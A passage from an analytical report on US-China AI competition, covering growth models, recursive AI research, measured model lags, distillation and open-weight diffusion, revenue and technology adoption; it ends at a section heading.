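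Analysts who multiply GDP by the growth of the workforce miss this ceiling. Even at an elasticity of 0.3, the illustrative 72 million American AI workers of 2025 should already have raised output by 13 per cent, but no such increase has occurred.

### Growth forecasts and measured productivity

Early forecasts by economists were low. Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade, or under 1 per cent in total. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and estimated 0.7 points a year. Both estimates predate AI agents that can work for hours without help, so they are mostly of historical interest.

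In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation speeds up research, which in turn speeds up automation. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, annual growth in American income per person rises from 2 per cent to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent above the old trend. If machines across the whole economy instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and nears 10 per cent by 2040. In that case, incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

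These speeds depend on a shaky measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate what share of its tasks each industry had automated in each year. On their main estimate, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers have at theirs. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) argues that the large gains will come late, because the economy must first automate the vast majority of its weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reads this as a forecast of modest effects in the medium term. The blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) quotes a figure of 13 per cent growth by 2040 for Jones's fastest case and considers it far too low. It expects at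 least 30 per cent, because it expects automation to come sooner. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

Epoch AI's 2025 growth model is one of the more optimistic. It links spending on chips to the share of tasks AI can do, and that share to output. Jones and Tonetti list it among several studies in which growth can become explosive once AI automates the production of both goods and ideas. Growth also becomes explosive in their own model under the same condition, so the dispute is largely about when the last bottlenecks will be removed, and whether all of them will be.

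Productivity statistics show little effect from AI so far. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds small effects on aggregate productivity and attributes the recent pickup to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a productivity measure that excludes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder. That measure rose by 0.07 per cent in the year to early 2026, while output per hour rose by about 2.5 per cent. A single year of such data is noisy, but a 13 per cent gain would probably show up in it.

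The data-centre boom has raised American GDP in a different way, through spending. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to simulate the years since mid-2024 without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on construction and equipment had raised GDP by about 0.3 per cent. The accompanying rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend, brings the total to about 0.6 per cent.

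The data-centre buildout has a small effect on GDP because most of the money goes abroad. Spending on data centres and their equipment had risen 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend, but imported equipment accounted for about 1 percentage point of that. The boom also pushed up interest rates, which held back housing and other investment. Furman estimates that the buildout's effect will be 0.45 per cent of GDP by the end of 2028 if data-centre spending levels off at the rate expected for the end of 2026.

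A much larger figure from Furman is still in circulation. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports Furman's calculation that American growth almost vanishes when data centres and related technology are left out. He subtracted them from the national accounts without allowing for the other investment that would have taken place with lower interest rates. The 2026 simulation allows for that investment, although Furman cautions in *What If?* that the Federal Reserve's model tends to produce small effects. Neither figure measures the work AI does. Furman sees signs of productivity gains but calls them "debatable and not large", and leaves them out of the simulation.

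### AI that speeds up AI research

The estimates so far treat AI as arriving from outside the economy. But the case for a decisive American lead depends on AI improving AI, so that gains compound. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which better AI systems enlarge the research workforce, which then produces better AI systems.

Whether the loop accelerates by itself depends on how much survives each turn. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express this as a product of three numbers:

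return to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of efficiency on AI ability > 1

The return to research is the percentage improvement in algorithms from 1 per cent more research effort. Each year, algorithms need about a third as much compute as the year before to get the same result, and research inputs have also roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return at 1. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 7 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points must in turn triple research effort, an increase of roughly 15 per cent per point.

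The measured effect is about 9 per cent. Engineers at Anthropic reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive, after a rise of 16 points since early 2025, but Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure an overestimate. But 9 per cent is an average over the period, and the effect seems to be growing. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. The loop was probably not self-sustaining by then, but it was close enough that errors in these rough inputs could change that conclusion.

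Bottlenecks limit research too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates progress in getting more research out of each chip from progress in reducing the share of research tasks that only people can do. If the tasks are complements, so that doing more of one can't make up for doing too little of another, the tasks that still need people soon limit how much additional AI research can contribute.

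Experiments could be another limit, because they need chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers can replace compute, using the spending of four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This gives an elasticity of 2.6, which, taken at face value, means researchers can make up for missing chips. But the largest models also grew, so an experiment near the frontier needed more compute. When Whitfill and Wu count such experiments instead of raw compute, the elasticity is about zero. They had only 27 observations and had to assume a fixed ratio of research compute to training compute, so we can't tell from their data which result is right.

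Whether researchers can replace compute matters especially for the United States and China. If they can't, and experiments limit research, a self-sustaining acceleration is unlikely, but the country with more chips keeps a faster pace of research. If they can, an acceleration is more plausible, and a country with fewer chips can take part in it.

AI research may also speed up before the wider economy does. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve first at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. A country could then lead in algorithms for years before the lead showed up in its GDP.

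*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that rapid technological progress will lead to an "industrial explosion", in which industry expands faster and faster. Robots would build factories that make more robots, so physical labour would grow along with mental labour, which would remove the bottleneck in the production function. But existing factories would have to build the first robots, and China has more factories.

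### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, a think tank that studies advanced AI, worked through what such growth would mean for rival countries in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He assumes that AI and robots can do both mental and physical work, so a country can turn output into more labour, and that labour into more output. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets larger. Davidson uses a hyperbolic equation:

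*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* *Y*₀ *t*)

*Y*₀ is starting output and *t* is time. The growth rate at any moment is a constant, *k*, times output, so the larger economy always grows faster. If one economy starts with an output of 1.2 and another with 1.0, and *k* is 0.03 a year, they initially grow at 3.6 and 3.0 per cent a year. The larger is 1.7 times the size of the smaller after 20 years, 3 times after 25 and 8 times after 27. Under exponential growth at equal rates, it would have stayed 1.2 times the size.

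Under this equation, China would outgrow the United States if both countries had the same *k*, because China's economy starts 34 per cent larger at purchasing power parity. The compute lead would have to raise the American *k* by more than 34 per cent to reverse this.

Countries that trade with each other grow as a bloc, so a country with 25 per cent of world output, roughly the American share at market exchange rates, could not outgrow a bloc of all the others. Davidson concludes that the leader needs more than 50 per cent. He thinks the United States could reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. He also thinks the United States and its allies together already have more than half. At purchasing power parity, however, the United States has only about 15 per cent, so it would have to more than triple its share.

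No country makes everything it needs, and Davidson accepts that a sudden break in trade could cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would keep its share and could recover quickly if growth was fast enough. It could also reduce its trade gradually, or threaten to end it to get better terms.

Davidson finds the spread of technology harder to answer. American AI companies would have abundant mental labour, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are in other countries. The companies would make the most money by combining their AI labour with these foreign resources. In Davidson's example, American AI systems teach German factory workers to build better robots. If several AI companies compete for the business, the German firms may keep most of the gains, as country B did in the trade example above. The new robots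 are also in Germany, and they build the next generation there.

The US government could forbid such sales, but American companies would lose revenue and perhaps customers to Chinese competitors. Davidson therefore expects one country to outgrow the rest only if it makes a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks this would most likely happen through a coalition of the United States and its allies that builds on export controls.

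Members of such a coalition might fear that a majority would later exclude them in the same way. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments could overcome this fear. He also considers whether a leader could make a temporary advantage permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

A single company would find it harder. Davidson puts the world's physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion would have to double it every month for nine months to pass that total. He expects physical capital to double about once a year soon after AI reaches human level, though he later wrote that a company might start with more advanced AI and so grow faster.

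### The replies

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied that Davidson overrates copying. People take months to take apart a new product and learn to make it. If AI has made the leader's progress 100 times faster, the product is obsolete before the copy is ready. Spying would also become harder, because few people would know the secrets. At that speed, a six-month lead equals 50 years of ordinary progress. Kokotajlo thinks even a small country with such a lead could outgrow the rest of the world, if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

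Davidson answered that the followers would have AI too, their own or rented from American companies, and would use it to copy faster. He accepted that a six-month gap during an explosion in AI research could be enormous. But he expects the easy improvements to run out. The followers would then get similar AI years before the slower expansion of industry ended. Kokotajlo expects the research explosion and the industrial expansion to overlap, so the leader would own most of the useful industry before anyone caught up.

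They also disagreed about foreign suppliers. Davidson said ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, could refuse poor terms from the leading AI company and wait six months for the second-placed one. Kokotajlo thought the leader could buy ASML, hack it or hire its suppliers. He added that European colonial powers built factories and railways on other people's land without losing control of the profits. Davidson found the comparison chilling, but replied that a government can tax production on its territory.

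Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment objected that economic size does not let a country dominate a nuclear power. The United States has an economy 15 times the size of Russia's and still cannot dictate to Russia. Davidson conceded that he had overlooked this, but suggested that a very large technological lead might eventually defeat nuclear deterrence.

Kokotajlo's argument is strong if the leader has AI far beyond everyone else's and can expand industry within months. Having seven times as many chips doesn't guarantee either condition. Davidson's version fits the present economy better, because AI companies already sell to customers worldwide and depend on suppliers in several countries.

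### When a lead of some months becomes permanent

The faster an economy grows, the larger the advantage from a head start. If two equal economies follow the same path six months apart, the leader is 1.5 per cent larger when growth is 3 per cent a year. It is 41 per cent larger if output doubles every year, 8 times as large if it doubles every two months, and 64 times as large if it doubles every month. If output doubles in about one year, as Davidson estimates, a six-month lead would be just enough to offset China's present advantage in total output.

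That advantage disappears when growth slows, because the follower reaches the same level six months later. For the lead to become permanent, several things have to happen together:

- AI research accelerates by itself, without waiting for more chips or people.
- AI and robots take over nearly all physical work, so that no weak links remain.
- Factories and robots double in less time than the length of the lead.
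- The leader, or its bloc, controls more than half of the machines and materials that growth needs, including those of suppliers such as ASML.
- Its government stops companies from selling the technology to rivals or building it on foreign soil.
- The leader uses its advantage to block rivals or claim new resources before growth slows.

A lead disappears if any of the first three conditions fails, because the follower then has time to catch up. It also disappears if companies keep selling AI wherever factories can use it. On the evidence to late 2026, the lead is more likely to disappear than to last, because the research loop falls short of its threshold and physical work still depends largely on people.

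The doubling time of robots and factories deserves the closest attention because it determines how many months of lead are enough. If industry began to double within months, China could start with three times the US manufacturing base, and a short American lead in AI might not last long enough to overcome that advantage.

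## Accounting for open-weight models and copying

A trained model is a file, and anyone with the file can run it. A rival can also copy much of what a model does without obtaining the file. The estimates of AI workers assumed that American and Chinese copies are equally good. Whether they are depends on how fast abilities spread between the two countries. Even if they are, the United States could still have an advantage if it runs more copies.

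### How an ability reaches a rival

The most direct route is for a developer to publish a model's trained parameters, or weights. Anyone can then run this open-weight model or fine-tune it, which means training it further for a particular job. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compared official releases with versions that outside developers had fine-tuned. In every size class, the best fine-tuned versions matched or beat the originals on standard tests, and small models gained the most.

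Developers also publish their methods. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, release technical reports as well as weights, and laboratories in both countries can use them. A laboratory that adopts a published method still has to do the training, so the method is more useful to one with plenty of chips.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The copier sends a strong model many questions and trains a second model to imitate the first model's answers. Otherwise, the copier would have to buy such worked examples from human experts or find them by long trial and error. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model through paid access, without permission.

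Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy essay, accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), which draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and official documents, found that the copying methods are becoming more sophisticated. But a laboratory that copies a model this way learns only what the answers show, and it still needs a fairly good model to start from and chips to train it. The company selling access to the original model can also close the accounts.

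Engineers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed. Stealing a model's weights would transfer the whole model at once. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the blogger scaling01 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. At one byte per parameter, it would fit on a single hard drive.

### Measuring the lag in months

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI. Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with the gap varying between 4 and 14 months.

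The lag also depends on how an analyst matches models, because companies release them weeks or months apart and two models rarely get the same score. scaling01 describes three ways to match them, which give different lags for Kimi K2.6. Moonshot released that model on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6 in data from Epoch AI.

- Counting from the first American model to score higher, Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, gives a lag of 5 months.
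- Counting from a leading American model that scored slightly lower, GPT-5 in August 2025, gives 8 months.
- Using the trend gives about 6 months. GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scored 6.6 points higher, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, treats models like students sitting an exam. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates both from the results:

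chance of success = σ(θ − δ)

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. CAISI then rescales the abilities so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800 and GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task. CAISI put DeepSeek about 8 months behind.

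DeepSeek's own estimate, in its technical paper, is that the model is 3 to 6 months behind, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The choice of tests probably explains the difference. On the tests DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro looks about as good as two-month-old American models. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44 per cent against GPT-5.5's 78.

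The same thing happened with GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. Z.ai ranked it between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. Private tests are better evidence because developers can train on public ones, deliberately or by accident. CAISI is not neutral, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. However, it committed to its tests before seeing DeepSeek's results.

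Other estimates cover different periods or skills. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) is the oldest. Edwards and Emberson's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026) compares open models with closed ones, regardless of country. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only cybersecurity skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as did Epoch AI in a study listed in its *Leading AI companies*.

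| Estimate | What it covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded Future, May 2025 | Chinese models in general | 3–6 |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese models in general | 7 on average |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Open-weight models | 4 |
| DeepSeek, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3–6 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cybersecurity | 4–7 |
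| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6–7 |

Seven months is a reasonable central estimate, with a range of about 4 to 9.

### Why a score gap of 2.7 per cent can be large

Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at a much smaller-sounding 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, gives about 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) and calls it the lowest on record.

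A percentage difference between scores means little on a scale with an arbitrary zero. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5.5 scored 158 in April 2026, so three years of rapid progress raised the score by 26 per cent. A gap of 2.7 per cent on that index would be about 4 points, or nearly four months of progress.

Easy tests also understate the differences between models, because strong models all score near the maximum. In CAISI's tests on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96 per cent. These scores look close, but DeepSeek made more than twice as many mistakes.

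Those extra mistakes matter most on long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps and any single error ruins it. A model that gets 99.5 per cent of steps right will finish 61 per cent of such tasks, while a model that gets 96.8 per cent right will finish 4 per cent. Real agents can notice and fix some of their errors, so the true difference is usually smaller.

Tests show a wider gap on long tasks than on short ones. AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short cybersecurity exercises but nearly seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. Chan, a China specialist who testified to Congress in April 2026, also saw a clear American lead on long tasks.

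Kimi K3 shows the same pattern on difficult tasks. It scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. But it did not manage to run code of its choice on any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for the gap. This is plausible because American companies block many requests for help with such attacks, which leaves few answers to copy.

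### From DeepSeek-R1 to late 2026

DeepSeek-R1 made the lag a political issue in January 2025, when its release wiped about $1 trillion off American technology shares. Since then, other developers have taken turns leading among Chinese models.

| Released | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 139 on Epoch AI's index |
| July 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking | 146 |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 146 |
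| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 148 |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 152 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Similar to GPT-5 of August 2025 |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Similar to GPT-5.2 of December 2025 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Ahead of GLM-5.2 on cybersecurity |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months behind on cybersecurity |
| November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | About 60% cheaper per task than its predecessor |

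DeepSeek-R1 was about 3 points behind OpenAI's o1, the leading American model at the time, and Kimi K2.6 was nearly 7 points behind GPT-5.5. That suggests the gap is widening, and Edwards and Emberson also found that the lag of open models had grown from three months to four. In cybersecurity, however, AISI found that the lag had shrunk from the 6 to 10 months seen through most of 2025. Overall, the lag has stayed at roughly half a year while both sides improved quickly.

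China's position doesn't depend on any single company. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts dozens of capable developers, including Meituan, which released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026. If a few fail or lose access to American models, others can take their place.

### Whether copying cancels a compute lead

If an American company published its best model, Chinese companies could run it within days. Copying the model would close the gap in the quality of AI workers but leave most of the gap in their number. In the illustration for the end of 2025, the United States had 72 million AI workers and China had 10 million. After such a release, China's workers would be as good as America's, but China would still have only 10 million. Its chips would limit the number, since just storing a model the size of Kimi K3 takes the memory of 35 H100s.

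A shortage of chips also slows the development of new models. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Their models lag by only several months, which is the best evidence that copying, talent and efficient methods can partly make up for having less compute.

In November 2026, the Commerce Department restricted overseas data centres that serve Chinese developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their blocks on distillation. These measures began to test how much Chinese developers depend on foreign help. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that they are delaying Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months and expects that interval to stretch to 12 months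 or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Doubling the interval would increase Moonshot's lag by as much as six months just before each release. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a possible lag of up to nine months.

### Efficient models

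Chinese models could partly make up for scarce chips by doing the same work with less compute. AISI found that, at the developers' list prices, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 for each cybersecurity task that it could solve reliably, while Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. If this 45-fold difference in price reflected an equal difference in compute, it would more than offset a sevenfold lead in chips.

The price gap mostly reflects factors other than compute. Opus 4.5 is a flagship model, and its price includes as large a margin as customers will accept. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of similar ability, and found V4 Pro between 53 per cent cheaper and 41 per cent more expensive, depending on the test. Even if V4 Pro were 53 per cent cheaper for all work and price were a fair guide to compute, the American lead in AI workers would fall only from 7 to 1 to about 3 to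 1.

Efficiency gains also spread. When DeepSeek publishes a way to save compute, American companies can apply it to seven times as many chips. The saving helps China more only where the United States already has all the AI workers it can use.

### Free models on other people's hardware

A company in Germany that downloads a Qwen model runs it on its own chips, so China's shortage of compute doesn't limit how far its open models spread. Chinese models' share of use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, rose from about 20 per cent in June 2025 to 48 per cent a year later, according to Bloomberg figures in Evli's *Do Chinese AI models threaten Anthropic?*. These figures probably overstate the popularity of Chinese models, because many customers of OpenAI and Anthropic buy from them directly. Jin and colleagues found that American and Chinese researchers use Chinese open models at similar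 rates, though these models hardly appear in American patents.

This spread gives China influence over the tools that others build on, and free improvements from outside developers. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, argues that it also strengthens Chinese industry. But the spread adds nothing to the Chinese workforce, because the AI workers in the German company do that company's work. It also weakens any American plan to deny AI to other countries, since they can get a free model that is half a year old.

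### The revenue argument

Cheap Chinese models could still damage the American lead by taking income that American companies need to pay for chips, but so far they have taken little. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the six leading Chinese AI companies earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Evli cites Bloomberg figures that put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $65 billion in July and OpenAI's at $40 billion in August, which would imply roughly $10 billion for the six Chinese companies.

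These totals are rough because companies count revenue differently. When a customer buys through a cloud platform, Anthropic records the full price as revenue and OpenAI records only its own cut, as Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* explains. But the gap is too large to be explained by accounting. Moonshot's annualized revenue was about $300 million in June, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI innovations like Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max*.

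Low revenue limits how many chips Chinese companies can buy, even when sellers and governments allow the sale. Compute makes up more than half of costs at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, and all three spent two to three times their revenue, according to Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*. Investors cover the difference. Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, reports that DeepSeek is raising at least $12 billion, more than the six companies' implied annual revenue.

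Open models threaten what American companies earn from older abilities. Once an open model reaches a given level, anyone can offer it for little more than the cost of running it, so American developers have about half a year to charge high prices for each advance. They would earn less from new models if most customers found last year's quality good enough. OpenAI cut its token prices by 20 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Xinhua's *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026), but either competition or falling costs could explain the cut.

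A fall in revenue would probably reduce chip purchases only gradually. The two companies' combined revenue is about a sixth of the $670 billion that the largest American technology companies are spending on computing clusters in 2026, and the technology companies can also draw on their other businesses. Investors' expectations of AI revenue matter more and can change quickly.

### Anthropic's case for a lead of 12 to 24 months

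Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories stay close to American ones by smuggling American chips or renting them abroad, and by distillation. If Washington closed both workarounds, Anthropic thinks the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It also argues that better algorithms would not let China catch up, because research also needs chips and will increasingly rely on AI.

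The essay sets out two scenarios. In the first, China doesn't match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and American AI becomes the standard in most of the world. In the second, Washington leaves the gaps open, so Chinese models stay only a few months behind. China then adopts them faster in its economy and army, and sells cheap data centres and models to poorer countries.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this policy, which would weaken its cheapest competitors and make its closed models harder to copy. The essay gives no calculation for the lead of 12 to 24 months. Epoch AI's record allows a partial check. The widest lag since 2023 was 14 months, so a 12-month lead is within the past range, but a 24-month lead would be far outside it.

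Some Chinese executives agree with part of the argument. At one conference, Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at under 20 per cent, and Zhipu's Tang Jie said the gap might be widening. Executives there blamed a shortage of compute, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*.

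Critics object to both halves of the policy. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique and treats the American accusations as political. Its description of the technique is fair, but it doesn't answer the charge of fraudulent accounts.

Jin and colleagues suggest that export controls push China towards open models, which are harder to contain. Around major American policy announcements, Chinese developers increased their weekly copying of open AI projects by 0.143 copies per project, compared with 0.012 for American developers. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but the study can't show that the controls caused the increase because other things happened in the same weeks.

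### Whether Chinese laboratories are closing their best models

Anthropic also says that Chinese laboratories now seem to be keeping their best models private, but the evidence is mixed. According to Epoch AI, Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max in September 2025 and Qwen 3.6 Plus in April 2026 only through its own service. Moonshot, however, released the weights of Kimi K2.6 immediately and those of Kimi K3 later, under its own licence.

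Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 after holding them back for about two weeks for security checks, and limited the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to selected partners and verified users, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. Chinese policy still favours openness, and President Xi Jinping called for open-source development at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference. Alibaba has closed some of its strongest models, but most of its rivals still publish theirs, with more delay and more conditions.

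If Chinese companies generally switched to closed models, foreign customers would have to use those models on Chinese-run servers. That would help the United States, because China is short of chips. But the switch would also give Chinese companies more income and make China's lag harder to measure, since tests of open models would overstate it.

### Worked example: what a lag is worth

At 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a lag of 3 months equals 3.5 points, 7 months about 8 points and 24 months 28 points. CAISI's scores can be used to convert a lag into chances of success. GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by 460 points, or 8 months, so the frontier moved about 58 points a month. The last three columns give the follower's success rate on tasks that the leader solves 99, 90 or 50 per cent of the time.

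| Lag | American progress of similar size | Leader's odds relative to follower's | Leader 99% | Leader 90% | Leader 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | GPT-5 to Gemini 3 Pro | 2.7 | 97% | 77% | 27% |
| 7 months | GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | 10 | 91% | 47% | 9% |
| 24 months | GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 | 2,800 | 3% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |

If China's AI models lagged US models by seven months, they would do nearly as well on routine work but succeed only about half as often on work that is fairly hard for US models. With seven times as many AI workers, the United States would then complete about 7.6 times as many of the easiest tasks as China and 13 times as many of the fairly hard ones. If China could copy US models perfectly, both ratios would fall to 7. With a 24-month lag, China would have almost no AI workers able to do the harder work that US models can do, however many chips it had.

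The 24-month row is much less certain than the others because it extends a short trend a long way. Claude Opus 4.6 scored only about 200 points more than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which roughly matched GPT-5, a model six months older than Opus 4.6. At that slower pace of about 200 points in six months, a 24-month lag would multiply the leader's odds by about 100, and a follower seven months behind would solve 70 per cent of the middle group instead of 47 per cent.

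## Comparing how fast each country puts AI to use

Chips and models raise output only when firms use them. China could get more from fewer chips and slightly older models if its firms adopted AI faster or used it better than American firms, and Beijing's strategy depends largely on their doing so.

### Spreading a technology or inventing it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that great powers rise more by spreading general-purpose technologies throughout their economies than by inventing them. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, has uses in most industries and keeps improving, but those industries benefit only after they adapt to it. In a 2023 ChinaTalk interview, *GPTs and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding describes how early factories drove all their machines from one steam engine through shafts and belts. Electricity raised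 productivity only after owners rebuilt the factories so that each machine had its own power source. Such changes have often taken four or five decades.

The rival view, leading-sector theory, holds that a country pulls ahead by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries. Its supporters want governments to fund advanced research and keep the results from leaking. Ding would rather governments train large numbers of ordinary engineers who can adapt an existing model for a hospital or a machine shop. He calls the schools and courses that produce these engineers "skill infrastructure". He bases his argument on past industrial revolutions and on Japan's failure to overtake the United States in the 1990s.

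Leading-sector theory favours the United States if the sector is chips, and China if it is batteries or electric vehicles. Ding expects the United States to do better at spreading AI, because it has a wider base of software engineers and its firms have adopted earlier digital technology more fully.

In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Daniel Drezner objects that nobody can reliably identify a general-purpose technology until it has changed the economy. Ding answers that patents give early signs, since researchers can count how many fields use a technology's vocabulary. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI might drive its own spread by replacing workers. If so, the delays Ding found in earlier cases may be a poor guide to AI.

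David Kang argues that China, because of its larger population, can match total American output with a quarter of the output per person. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and cites Beckley's measure, which counts both. Kang is right if power is measured by total output, because China could remain worse than the United States at spreading technology and still have the larger economy.

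### Ding's evidence on China

*The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024) argues that analysts judge China mainly by its capacity to innovate and should give more weight to its capacity to adopt new technologies. The usual indicators of innovation are research spending, scientific papers and patents. For adoption, Ding looks at how many firms use a technology and how well universities and leading companies pass knowledge on to others.

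On these measures, China is much less able to adopt new technology than to develop it. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), Chinese businesses have been slow to adopt digital factories, industrial robots, smart sensors and important industrial software. Ding compares this with the Soviet Union in the 1960s, which had excellent scientists but a planned economy that spread their work poorly.

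Comparing China to the Soviet Union seems too harsh, because China has so many competing private firms. Ding's evidence also comes mostly from before the spread of generative AI. Data from 2025 and 2026 still support him on business software and on how thoroughly firms use AI, but not on how many firms use it. The evidence on robots is mixed.

### Which adoption figures can be compared

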